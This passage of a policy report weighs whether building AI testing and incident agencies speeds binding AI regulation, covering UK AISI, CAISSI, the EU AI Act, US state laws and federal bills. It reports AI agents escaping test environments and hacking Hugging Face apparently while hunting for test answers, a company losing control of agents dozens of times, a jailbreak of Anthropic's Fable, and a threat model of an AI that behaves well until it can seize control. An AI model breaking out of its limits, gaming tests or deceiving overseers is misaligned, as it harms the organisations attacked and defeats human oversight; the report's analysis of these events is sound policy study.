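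Other biosecurity groups mostly ask for measures in the same range. RAND published nine proposals against AI-enabled bioweapons that week, which combine more controls with public health preparedness (Axios, *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons*, 2026). SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* asks the government to secure meaningful access to frontier models for independent evaluators, because companies often decide the scope of the tests. The Belfer Center's *The Dual-Use Frontier of AI-Enabled Biotechnology* goes further. It says the United States has no comprehensive system that gives officials authority to stop a deployment, and proposes that government-licensed auditors enforce safeguards on frontier models.

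Biosecurity specialists who publish honestly will also sometimes produce evidence that could make limits look less urgent. According to Homeland Security Newswire's *Our Picks*, SecureBio and RAND studied transcripts from a 2025 trial in which novices attempted laboratory work with the help of language models, and found that the models frequently gave incorrect advice. The models in that trial are now old, so the finding is weak reassurance about current ones, but a legislator who wanted to postpone a bill could still quote it.

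It is less clear that public spending on resilience created these advocates. Foundations have paid for much of the independent work on biosecurity, and some people may have chosen careers in preparedness because they were already worried about pandemics. Government service gave Sherwood-Randall, Cameron and Jha detailed knowledge of how the system fails, and enough standing for legislators to take their proposals seriously. But they made these proposals after leaving office, and when their report appeared, the White House pandemic office they might have expected to take it up had only just regained a single official.

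## What AI testing and incident bodies have done for AI law

Governments have had bodies that test AI models or collect reports of AI incidents only since 2023, so their history is much shorter than that of cybersecurity or biodefence. But governments that hired experts before legislating can be compared with those that legislated first. If preparation leads to regulation, the governments that hired experts first should by now be moving towards binding limits on developers.

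| Government | What came first | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| UK | Testing body, 2023 | No law on frontier developers |
| US (federal) | Testing body, 2023 | No law on frontier developers |
| European Union | Law, agreed in December 2023 | Binding duties, with power to withdraw a model |
| California | Law, 2025 | Disclosure and incident reporting in force |
| New York | Law, finalised in March 2026 | Disclosure and incident reporting from 2027 |
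| Illinois | Law, July 2026 | Disclosure, incident reporting and yearly audits to come |

The four governments that started with a law show that a legislature can act without a testing body of its own. They are not evidence of how often legislating first succeeds, because they all have a law by definition. The UK and the US federal government are more informative, since each has had a testing body for about three years and neither has passed a law on frontier developers.

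### Britain's experts and the missing bill

Britain deliberately chose to build its capacity to test AI before legislating. In October 2023 Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, argued that the government should not rush to write laws for a technology it did not yet understand, and announced an institute to test AI models, UK AISI. If a lack of understanding was holding back legislation, UK AISI's work should have been reducing that obstacle since then.

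UK AISI has become good at its job. *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, an article in the AI policy publication Transformer, reports that the safety documents for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that UK AISI found and none that its American counterpart, CAISI, found. UK AISI also contributes to existing regulatory regimes and works with the National Cyber Security Centre. Jade Leung, UK AISI's chief technology officer, advises the prime minister on AI.

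None of this has produced a frontier AI bill. Labour won the 2024 election on a manifesto that promised binding regulation of the few companies developing the most powerful models. The government's September 2026 update on AI lists no such bill, although the update came out several weeks after OpenAI admitted that its models had broken into another company's systems.

Press reports in early 2025 said ministers had delayed the UK's AI bill partly to stay in step with the Trump administration. Ministers also wanted AI companies to invest in Britain. A shortage of expertise is an unlikely explanation for the delay. In Pahle and colleagues' terms, UK AISI lowered the institutional barrier, but the fear of losing business to other countries remained.

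UK AISI may also have given ministers something to offer instead of a bill, as Sunak did in 2023, but nobody knows whether Britain would have legislated without it. Its expertise may have had more effect on law abroad. It hosts the secretariat of the *International AI Safety Report*, which governments in many countries receive, so comparing countries could miss part of its influence.

### Law first in the European Union

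Legislators wrote the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models without a European body that tested frontier models. The European Commission's 2021 proposal had no separate rules for general-purpose models. The European Parliament added some after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and negotiators agreed on the Act in December 2023. The Commission set up the EU AI Office in early 2024 to apply these rules.

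Developers of the most capable models must test them, reduce the severe risks they find, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents without undue delay. The code of practice that many large developers have signed sets deadlines for these reports, from two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for some other harms. The Commission can demand documents, test a model itself, and fine a company up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also require a company to restrict or withdraw a model. This power makes these rules restrictive AI regulation even under the strict definition, although developers don't need permission in advance.

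The EU roughly followed Scenario E in the worked example, where nobody invests beforehand and the law funds the staff. The Act also gave those staff time to prepare. Its duties on general-purpose models began in August 2025, but it gave the Commission no power to enforce them until August 2026, more than two and a half years after negotiators agreed the text.

The office still had to hurry. Outside experts led the drafting of the code of practice, which came out in July 2025, two months late and only weeks before the duties began. The enforcement powers are so new that it is unclear whether the office can use them against a company that resists.

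### Where three US states send incident reports

In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, California's first attempt at an AI safety law, which would have required outside safety audits and a "kill switch" (CalMatters, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, 2026). He then asked a small group of experts for advice, and legislators credited their recommendations in the opening of SB 53, which he signed in September 2025. As with the federal law on cyber incidents, a temporary panel gave legislators ideas they might otherwise have needed an agency to develop.

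SB 53 covers developers that train a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, and places extra duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the statute in a database of AI laws, shows how information is supposed to travel from a company to the legislature:

- A developer reports a critical safety incident to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours.
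- Large developers also send the office confidential summaries, normally every three months, of any assessments of catastrophic risk from their own internal use of their models.
- The office may pass incident reports to the legislature, the governor or the federal government. From 2027 it must also give the legislature and the governor an anonymised annual report.
- The Department of Technology recommends each year whether to change which models and companies the law covers.

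New York and Illinois copied much of this but set shorter deadlines and chose different agencies.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who receives incident reports | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general |
| Usual deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Independent audit | Not required | Not required | Every year |
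| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, but main duties possibly a year later |

New York's office may be the strongest of the three agencies because it can write detailed rules, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. The office will also assess large developers and publish annual reports, while the attorney general can take companies to court, according to Government Technology. IRMI, an insurance research company, notes that incident reports to the office must include when the incident happened, why it qualifies, and whether it involved a developer's internal use of a model.

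In Illinois, the 72 hours start when a developer learns enough to reasonably believe that an incident occurred. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) adds that developers must send their audit reports to the emergency agency and the attorney general within 30 days of receiving them, and publish a redacted version. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* says the Act takes effect in January 2027, while Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) says the core duties begin in January 2028. Both could be right if the Act takes effect a year before those duties begin.

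California and Illinois both chose agencies whose main work is preparing for emergencies such as floods and fires. This gives the capacity view some support, since earlier investment in resilience had given legislators an office ready to receive reports. The third agency, New York's Department of Financial Services, already required banks to report cyber incidents within 72 hours. But none of the three was known for expertise in frontier AI, and there is little sign that any of them pressed for these laws. Tech Jacks Solutions, a compliance website citing a local news service, says that the Illinois emergency agency, Anthropic and others contributed to amendments to the Illinois bill, which added some requirements and delayed the deadline by a year. If that account is right, an emergency agency helped shape a law on AI developers, though the site gives no detail about what the agency wanted.

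### CAISSI's testers and its budget

In 2023, the US government created the body now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The Trump administration removed "safety" from its name in 2025, and it took its current name in autumn 2026. It is part of NIST, an agency within the Commerce Department.

Transformer reports a widespread view that the centre's testers are among the best technical staff in Washington. They include Paul Christiano, who used to lead work on aligning OpenAI's models with human intentions. But companies don't have to give them models, and officials don't have to follow their advice. Congress has never passed a law setting out the centre's duties.

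Reports of the centre's budget differ depending on whether they count a loan. Congress provides $10 million a year, the figure in the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). The centre also has a $10 million loan from the Technology Modernization Fund, split across two years. Transformer adds half the loan to the annual appropriation and gets about $15 million for 2026.

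Comparisons with Britain differ for the same reason. The Associated Press puts UK AISI's budget at about eight times CAISI's, while Transformer puts it at almost six times. Both imply a British budget of $80 million to $90 million. Unless Congress replaces the loan, CAISI will lose a third of its current funding when the loan runs out.

The centre has also lost leaders and can say much less in public. In April 2026 the White House removed the centre's new head, Collin Burns, four days after he started. Transformer attributes this partly to the administration's hostility to Anthropic, where Burns had worked. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST now runs the centre as acting director. In May the Commerce Department deleted from its website a description of the centre's testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. In June the administration stopped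 the centre from publishing its assessments of models.

In November the Associated Press, citing two unnamed former officials, reported that CAISSI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The White House did not answer specific questions about the centre. Critics worry that political staff could alter or bury inconvenient findings, while others hope that being closer to the president will bring the centre more money and attention. CISA has even less of a public role, since public discussion of the government's new AI task force has left it out (Geller 2026, *As the White House touts its AI task force*).

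### Blocking and reopening Mythos and Fable

In the summer of 2026 the US government restricted a frontier developer more severely than any of the state laws would. Its export controls forced Anthropic to withdraw its models Mythos and Fable. The National Law Review links the withdrawal to President Trump's executive order of 2 June. But that order rules out mandatory licensing and only sets up a voluntary arrangement, in which developers give the government access to a new model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners. Transformer describes the government's action as an export control imposed by the Commerce Department.

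The testing centre had little influence on the decision. According to Transformer, its staff seem to have tested the model a few days before it went offline, and Fall reportedly received a briefing on what it could do. But Transformer attributes the outcome to a struggle among people close to the president, including his former AI adviser David Sacks, his chief of staff Susie Wiles and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Fall later held technical meetings with Anthropic, but it was Wiles and Bessent who pressed the Commerce Department to work with the company on restoring access. The centre also played only a minor role when the administration delayed and then approved GPT-5.6.

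The strictest US action against a frontier model so far did not depend on the government's AI testers, which counts against the capacity view. It resembles the pipeline directives of 2021, when the TSA could act within weeks because it already had the legal authority. However, the block did not last, and it left no standard for the next model. Because the centre's assessments are unpublished, outsiders can't check what danger justified the block or what had changed when it ended. Giving experts a formal role might have made the decision easier to defend and repeat.

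### CAISSI and UK AISI on the same checklist

The six questions suggested earlier for judging a new agency produce almost the same answers for CAISSI and UK AISI.

| Question | CAISSI | UK AISI |
|---|---|---|
| Who pays? | Taxpayers, with part of this year's money on loan | Taxpayers |
| Can it compel data? | No | No |
| Can it publish its findings? | Not its model assessments, since June 2026 | Yes, and companies also publish some of them |
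| Does a statute protect it? | No | No |
| Must it also promote the industry? | Its parent department must | Its parent department must |
| Where do its staff go next? | Unclear, though some came from AI developers | Unclear, though some have close links to government |

UK AISI has far more money and influence than CAISI but not much better legal protection. The main difference is political support. Ministers in two British governments have backed UK AISI, though a future minister could treat it as the White House has treated CAISI.

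What happened to CAISSI looks more like political control than regulatory capture. Carpenter and Moss would call it capture only if there were evidence that the industry intended to weaken the centre and acted to do so. Sacks was a technology investor before he joined the administration, and some companies may prefer a quiet testing body. But OpenAI publicly asked for more support for the centre, and the White House apparently removed Burns partly because it disliked an AI company. The result for the public may be much the same, because either way the experts can't say openly what they have found.

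The companies' promises to use independent evaluators add to the uncertainty about CAISSI's job. One researcher asked in an Associated Press interview what role would remain for government testing if companies hired their own evaluators.

### Who discovered the summer 2026 incidents

The capacity view predicts that public agencies will collect data on harm and legislators will use it. In the summer of 2026, AI agents from leading developers escaped from test environments and broke into other organisations' systems. Legislators did use the evidence, but hardly any of it came from government monitoring.

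The best-known attack, on the AI model and dataset host Hugging Face, began during an internal OpenAI test of models' hacking skills. Hugging Face's investigators reconstructed about 17,600 actions the agent took between 9 and 13 July, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. They believe it was looking for the answers to the test instead of solving the problems. OpenAI said in a statement, quoted in Common Dreams' *Calls for Guardrails Grow as OpenAI Discloses 'Unprecedented' Autonomous Cyber Attack*, that Hugging Face had detected, contained and disclosed the intrusion before OpenAI established that its models were responsible.

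| What became known | Where the evidence came from |
|---|---|
| An AI agent had broken into Hugging Face | The victim, on 16 July |
| OpenAI's models had done it | OpenAI, the following week |
| Anthropic's models had entered three other organisations' systems | Anthropic, in July |
| OpenAI's agents had interacted unexpectedly with two federal agencies' websites | OpenAI's own review, in September |
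| OpenAI counted more than 80 incidents, of which it had made 27 public | OpenAI's statements to California's investigators, according to the state |

Outside evaluators added detail but had to work on the company's terms. Chris Painter, president of the evaluation organisation METR, told Congress that METR had investigated the Hugging Face attack at OpenAI's invitation. *Senators press Trump admin to rally federal government around AI safety, security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that nondisclosure agreements let such researchers publish some findings, including risks of catastrophe, but restrict what they can say about the rest.

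The last row of the table is the best evidence that a government can learn more by using its legal powers. CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* reports that the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation and issued a subpoena, which he announced on 30 September. He sued OpenAI on 16 November, and his complaint says the company admitted to investigators that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. These were not necessarily successful attacks, and no court has tested the claims. It is also unclear whether OpenAI gave the figure because of the subpoena. But the public learned the figure from prosecutors with general legal powers, and neither the state's emergency office nor the federal testing centre appears to have been involved.

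Neither body could have spotted these incidents. CAISSI tests the models that companies choose to give it, and these agents misbehaved inside a company's private test. The monitoring that Whittlestone and Clark proposed in 2021 would also have missed the incidents, because it covered only what a customer could buy.

California's new reporting duty did not help either, because of how SB 53 defines a critical safety incident (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). Loss of control over a model counts only if someone dies or is injured. Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts, but the law defines such a risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. Developers must also report a model that deceives them to get around their controls, if this materially increases catastrophic risk. A lawyer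 might have argued that this last provision covered the Hugging Face attack, but the attack injured nobody and clearly fell outside the rest. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, has called the gap a mistake.

Even a broader law would need to define clearly what counts as one incident. Two US senators wrote in October that hundreds, and possibly tens of thousands, of incidents might have occurred for months without OpenAI's staff noticing. California's figure is about 80, and the two estimates probably differ because they use different definitions as well as different evidence. An agency with technical staff could help legislators decide what a company must report.

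### What legislators did with the evidence

On 18 September Newsom asked the Office of Emergency Services and another state agency to recommend, by 16 November, changes to the law, CalMatters reported. He wanted proposals on placing outside evaluators in AI companies, verifying companies' safety frameworks, requiring a kill switch, and extending incident reporting to "a range of loss-of-control incidents". He had also raised the possibility of a special legislative session.

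This is the closest any AI incident body has come to the role described in the capacity view. An office that had received AI incident reports for less than a year was helping to draft stricter rules for the companies that file them. But the reports did not prompt the request, since the attack had not met the reporting threshold. Several of the proposals also came from SB 1047, which legislators had written before the office had any role in AI. Newsom's term ends in January 2027, which leaves him little time to turn the recommendations into law.

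OpenAI supported part of this, asking California to require companies to monitor models during training and testing for behaviour that could breach another organisation's security, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. The attack therefore created support for extending an existing duty, much as the idea of ratcheting out predicts. Extending SB 53 would have been harder if the law had not already named the companies and an office to receive their reports.

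The legislators who wrote the three state laws were less confident that legislation could keep up. In early September, Wiener and his counterparts in New York and Illinois called on AI companies to negotiate a pact on the pace of development, with independent verification. KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026) quotes them as saying the pact would not replace government action, but that AI was likely to advance faster than governments could act.

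Senators Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, and Mike Rounds, a Republican, used the incidents to argue for a larger CAISSI. In an October letter, they asked for the centre to lead on safety standards, including standards for the environments in which companies test their models. They also asked for the centre and the national laboratories to become federal testing sites. More than 100 House Democrats asked the Speaker to cancel a recess and hold a vote on AI safeguards.

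These responses support a weaker form of the data mechanism. Evidence of harm gave legislators new proposals and more reason to act, but they did not need a public agency to collect it. Instead, they relied on Hugging Face to disclose the incident and OpenAI to confirm what had happened. A victim with more to lose, such as a hospital, might have kept quiet, and a less forthcoming developer might never have admitted that the agent was its own.

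CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that Attorney General Bonta is suing under existing public nuisance and unfair competition law. He wants an injunction, an order to remove the alleged danger, and penalties of $2,500 against each defendant for every violation. If he wins, a court could limit how OpenAI tests its models. A separate accusation also came from outside the responsible agency. The Midas Project, a nonprofit, says OpenAI broke SB 53 by failing to publish promised risk assessments for its latest models (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*).

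### The federal bills after the November elections

Voters made AI harder for Congress to ignore. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) cites an exit poll in which 56% said that AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. The question combined AI with data centres, so some of those voters may have cared more about electricity bills than dangerous models. Voters also passed more than 40 local and state measures to restrict data centres.

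The Democrats won both chambers, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). To override a presidential veto, they would still need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. That matters because the administration prefers voluntary arrangements. In September, Trump and leading companies signed an accord that relies on the companies' own controls, and the vice president praised working with the companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

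Members of both parties have nevertheless proposed binding rules, and they have chosen a wide range of agencies to apply them.

| Proposal | Main agency | Strongest power over developers | Latest reported status |
|---|---|---|---|
| American AI Security Act | National Security Agency (NSA), with rules from the Commerce Department | Review before release | Introduced on 10 November and sent to two committees |
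| FRONTIER Act | Commerce Department | Emergency order to suspend a model's development or use | In committee, with one sponsor rewriting it |
| AI Security and Innovation Act | CAISSI | None | Approved in committee on 25 June |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Department of Homeland Security | Shutdown order after certain catastrophic incidents | Its sponsor plans to push it in the new Congress |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | A new agency | Ban on releasing superintelligence, and a pause on advanced development until the agency exists | Introduced in September |

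The AI Security and Innovation Act would put the testing centre into law. Its sponsor is Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). MeriTalk's *Obernolte Plans to Introduce Bill to Permanently Establish CAISI* reports him saying that the centre's tests would give existing regulators in each industry a "toolbox", and that each new president should not have to start a new agency. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, agreed that the centre should be permanent but wanted it to focus on standards.

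The bill would raise the centre's funding to only $20 million, because a House rule prevents the committee from authorising more. An earlier draft, the Great American AI Act, would have authorised $100 million a year for fiscal years 2027 to 2029, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that none of the 11 AI bills the committee had approved, including Obernolte's, had reached the House floor by mid-September. Obernolte hoped at the time to combine parts of the package for a vote in December.

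Obernolte's FRONTIER Act, written with the Democrat Lori Trahan, would go much further. Developers would have to publish plans for managing severe risks, report incidents and accept independent audits. The Commerce Secretary could suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", a power near the top of the ladder of restrictiveness. But the bill would also replace the frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois with federal rules. Trahan is now rewriting it, possibly without Obernolte's support, so that it would override only weaker state laws.

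The American AI Security Act, sponsored by Democrat Josh Gottheimer and Republican Mike Lawler, is the clearest federal proposal for mandatory testing before release. MeriTalk reports that developers would have to give the NSA access to a model and to information about its training and safety tests. The NSA would have 30 days to look for dangerous cyber, chemical, biological or radiological capabilities, and could take another 30. A company would generally have to carry out the agency's recommendations before releasing the model.

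Gottheimer argues for using a government agency because outside testers lack the capacity and security clearances to replace it. The NSA has both, along with standing in Washington that CAISSI lacks. However, it does most of its work in secret, so legislators and the public might learn little from its reviews that could inform later laws. It also uses software flaws to spy on other countries, so it could have conflicting interests when it reviews a model that is very good at finding them.

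Most of these proposals give a cabinet secretary or the NSA the power to stop a developer, and give CAISSI work on tests and standards. Drafters may want someone politically accountable to make such a serious decision. CAISSI's place in a department that exists to promote economic growth may also count against it. Transformer reports that some House members have discussed moving the centre to the departments responsible for energy, defence or diplomacy. One section of the Great American AI Act would have let CAISSI license the private organisations that audit AI models, which would have made it close to a regulator.

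Gottheimer's position is also some evidence against the replacement view. In his speech calling for mandatory reviews, he also asked for more money and staff for CISA to help protect hospitals, water systems and power grids. At least one sponsor of a strict bill evidently treats resilience and regulation as parts of the same programme. A new cross-party House caucus on AI safety plans to respond rapidly to incidents, using members' contacts in industry and the intelligence agencies to find out what happened and inform Congress. Its members might have less need to do this themselves if a federal body already investigated AI incidents.

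As with the DNA screening bills, sponsors will have to reintroduce any of these that have not passed by early January 2027. If the American AI Security Act became law in its present form, its strictness would depend on the NSA's staffing, because the bill allows a company to release its model if the government fails to finish the review on time. An agency with too few testers would let models through without a completed review.

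## Whether the capacity can be ready in time

The worked example gives the chance that a government gets a workable rule on AI developers, but not how soon. For many harms, a late rule is still useful. Ransomware attacks will continue for years, so a rule that takes effect in 2032 can prevent some in 2033. But a late rule can't help if a permanent harm has already happened.

### Why a sudden takeover is the hardest case

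Timing matters most if an AI system could improve itself quickly and take control with little warning. Once AI systems can do most of the work of AI research, they can help build a more capable successor, which then does the research faster. If the first round of this takes six months and each later round takes half as long as the one before, the second round ends after nine months, the third after ten and a half, and all later rounds within the year. An official who recognised the danger at the end of the third round would have about six weeks to stop the process.

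Most of the mechanisms behind the capacity view would fail against an AI system capable of taking control. Incidents can be recorded only after they happen, and the chance to pass new laws usually comes after a disaster that people survive. But such a system might behave well until nobody could stop it. An agency would therefore help only if it had already produced binding limits, or if officials could act on its advice within days under powers they already held.

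Progress may not accelerate like this, because the supply of chips and the time experiments take could limit AI research even if the systems doing it became much faster. Each round of research might then take as long as the last.

### How long the ordinary route takes

The table gives dates for the cases in earlier sections.

| Rules | Preparation began | Law passed | Duties in force |
|---|---|---|---|
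| US cyber incident reporting | CISA, November 2018 | March 2022 | Expected early 2027 |
| EU security rules for digital products | ENISA, 2004 | 2024 | September 2026 to December 2027 |
| UK security rules for connected devices | National Cyber Security Centre, 2016 | 2022 | April 2024 |
| US controls on possessing dangerous pathogens | CDC rules on transfers, 1996 | June 2002 | 2003 |
| US DNA screening | Federal guidance, 2010 | Not passed | None |
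| UK and US federal laws on frontier AI | Testing bodies, 2023 | Not passed | None |
| EU rules for frontier AI | No testing body beforehand | Agreed December 2023 | August 2025, enforceable from August 2026 |
| California's frontier AI law | No new agency | September 2025 | January 2026 |

Where a law followed preparation, it came three to 20 years later. These figures partly overstate the delay, because ENISA, founded in 2004, was not set up to regulate smart speakers. They also leave out the cases where no law has passed.

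Putting a law into effect often takes longer than passing it. Congress passed the cyber reporting law 40 months after it created CISA, but 57 months later, in December 2026, its reporting duties still did not apply. California's law took effect within about four months, but it requires only disclosure and incident reporting. The EU gained an enforceable power to withdraw a model 32 months after it agreed on the text of its law.

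### What officials can do in days

Governments move much faster when they already have the power to act. The TSA issued its first pipeline directive within three weeks of the Colonial Pipeline attack, and the Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models about a day after hearing of a problem.

The problem was a jailbreak, a technique for getting around a model's safeguards. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on 11 June that Amazon's researchers had found a jailbreak for Fable, which had gone on sale two days earlier. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that the government called Anthropic at 1 p.m. the next day and gave it 90 minutes to withdraw both models. The export control letter followed early that evening, and the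 models were offline by about 10 p.m.

Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the letter relied on a 2018 export control law and a regulation meant to keep sensitive items from foreign military intelligence. Commerce had not previously treated giving someone access to a model as an export. Charlie Bullock, a legal researcher, told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was "on very shaky legal ground". A company that fought such an order in court might win, or at least gain time.

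### Whether experts improved the fast decision

Officials learned of the jailbreak from one of Anthropic's main investors, not from their own testers. A source close to Anthropic told Axios that the company had notified the government several times about the planned release and heard no objection. NDTV's *Inside 24-Hour Talks That Led White House To Act*, which relays Politico's reporting, names seven officials who took part in the discussions but identifies none as coming from the federal testing centre, then called CAISI.

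The government did have other experts. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the National Security Agency had pushed for emergency export controls before Fable's release. We Got This Covered, also citing Politico, reports a senior White House official's claim that the NSA had verified Amazon's findings. This claim is second-hand and comes from an administration defending its decision, but it suggests that officials bypassed the testing centre and still drew on other experts.

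Officials needed to confirm that the jailbreak worked, which was probably the easier part, and to find out how much it would help an attacker who could already use other models. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that several less capable models could find the same software flaws. Amazon's report also included one demonstration of how to exploit a flaw, and every model Anthropic tested could reproduce it, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but Katie Moussouris, a security executive with whom Anthropic shared Amazon's report, also told Axios that the government's response seemed out of proportion to the findings. A prepared team might have compared the models in the same way in a day or two.

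The testing centre had a clearer role in ending the restrictions. Anthropic trained a new filter that it says blocks the technique in over 99% of cases but also refuses harmless requests more often. It also says the centre's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extremely strong. The government lifted the restrictions on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them.

Expertise could have helped more if someone had agreed beforehand on what would justify an emergency order. Anthropic points out that governments have no agreed standard for when to act on a jailbreak. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, it is drafting a scale based on four questions:

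- How far does the jailbreak take an attacker beyond existing tools?
- For how many kinds of attack does it work?
- How much effort does it take to turn it into a real attack?
- How easily can someone find or obtain it?

A public agency could write such a scale in advance, and would be less likely than the companies to set a self-serving threshold, but officials would still have to use the scale. An unwelcome finding from the testing centre might have changed nothing in June, because the decision depended so much on relations between Anthropic and the White House.

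The government would also need different powers to respond to a sudden takeover. The June order restricted foreign nationals' access, and Anthropic withdrew the models from everyone because it couldn't check users' nationality. If the dangerous model were unreleased, a similar order might not stop American employees from running it inside the company.

The AI Kill Switch Act would leave a similar gap. It covers systems offered to other people and excludes incidents during structured testing, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Companies would have 15 days to report an incident, which could be too long if control of an AI system were at stake. The FRONTIER Act's proposed power to suspend development or internal use would fit the takeover case better.

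### How fast AI is changing

METR measures AI progress by a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes 50% of the time. UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) puts the recent doubling time of the time horizon on cyber tasks at 4.2 months, measured at an 80% success rate. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) also gives a doubling time of roughly four months.

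If the length of tasks AI can complete doubled every four months, it would double about 14 times in the 57 months from March 2022 to December 2026. That is enough to go from one-minute tasks to 273-hour tasks, or nearly seven working weeks. This calculation applies a recent pace to earlier years when progress was slower. At the seven-month doubling time that METR found for 2019 to 2025, the length would double only about eight times.

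During CISA's rulemaking, the time horizons METR measured in AI models doubled at least eight times. GPT-4, released in March 2023, had a time horizon of about three and a half minutes. In March 2026, METR evaluated an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and estimated a time horizon of at least 16 hours.

The trend may not hold, because money, chips or useful training data could run short. METR warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. A longer time horizon on test problems doesn't establish that a model could run a research programme, let alone take control of anything.

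Published forecasts differ by decades, partly because they are about different events:

- Jack Clark, who co-wrote the 2021 proposal for government monitoring of AI, gave about a 30% chance by 2027 that an AI system would build its successor with no human involvement, and roughly 60% by the end of 2028. The Decoder reported this in *Anthropic co-founder maps out how recursive AI improvement could outpace the humans...* (2026).
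- The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives a median date of 2050 among experts for artificial general intelligence, assuming it arrives before 2100. The median among forecasters with strong track records was 2047. The definition is demanding: AI must outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every occupation that is mainly non-physical.

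Clark works at a company with a stake in rapid progress. The institute has said that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. Neither forecast gives the probability of a takeover, since an AI system could build its successor without escaping human control. But if Clark is right, the event that would start the process could happen before an agency founded today finishes its first major rule.

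### Adding time to the worked example

Suppose a system that could take control has a 20% chance of arriving each year. This number is invented, like the others in the worked example. The chance that the system has not arrived is 64% after two years (0.8 × 0.8) and 33% after five. The chance of having a workable rule in time is the chance of a workable rule multiplied by the chance that the system has not arrived when the rule takes effect.

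Suppose also that a government with an experienced agency can bring a rule into force in two years, and one without an agency needs five. To isolate the effect of speed, assume that in both cases a window opens with probability 0.5 and the state can enforce the law with probability 0.6. Without the agency, a law has a 0.6 chance of passing and a 0.33 chance of taking effect in time, so the chance of a workable rule in time is 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.33, or about 6%. With the agency, a chance of passage of about 0.31 would give the same 6%. Saving three years therefore makes up for losing almost half the chance of passing the law.

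More generally, if the system has a chance *h* of arriving in a given year and the agency saves *d* years, the chance of passage can fall by a proportion of 1 − (1 − *h*)<sup>*d*</sup> before the advantage disappears.

| Chance of arrival each year | Agency saves six months | Agency saves one year | Agency saves three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3% | 5% | 14% |
| 20% | 11% | 20% | 49% |
| 50% | 29% | 50% | 88% |

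In one of Hagmann and colleagues' experiments, offering a nudge cut support for a carbon tax by about a fifth. If preparation reduced the chance of passing an AI law by the same proportion, and the annual risk were 20%, an agency would have to save slightly more than a year to compensate. This comparison is very rough because support in a survey doesn't translate directly into votes in a legislature.

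In the bottom row, where the system has a 50% chance of arriving each year, speed is extremely valuable. But the system then has a 75% chance of arriving within two years, so most attempts to regulate would be too late with or without an agency.

### If progress is slower or warnings come first

Slower progress would make the capacity view much more plausible. The chance of the system not arriving within eight years, CISA's age in November 2026, is 17% at a 20% annual risk but 66% at a 5% risk. At the lower risk, an agency could survive a round of cuts, miss several deadlines and still help produce a rule in time.

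A series of smaller incidents could also help, even if progress stayed fast. Less capable models may try to get around their controls and fail before a more capable one succeeds, which would give officials evidence and practice. The attack on Hugging Face was a warning of this kind. Broadband Breakfast reports that Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act two days after OpenAI disclosed its role in the attack. But four months later, in late November, the bill was still in committee. Because it excludes structured testing, it might not cover the attack that prompted it.

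Smaller incidents could also have the opposite effect. If companies contained each one without lasting damage, legislators might conclude that existing arrangements worked.

### Building agencies or legislating directly

In the earlier example, investing in an agency beforehand and passing a law that paid for new staff each gave a 15% chance of a workable rule. Once timing is considered, the better choice depends on whether legislators can act now.

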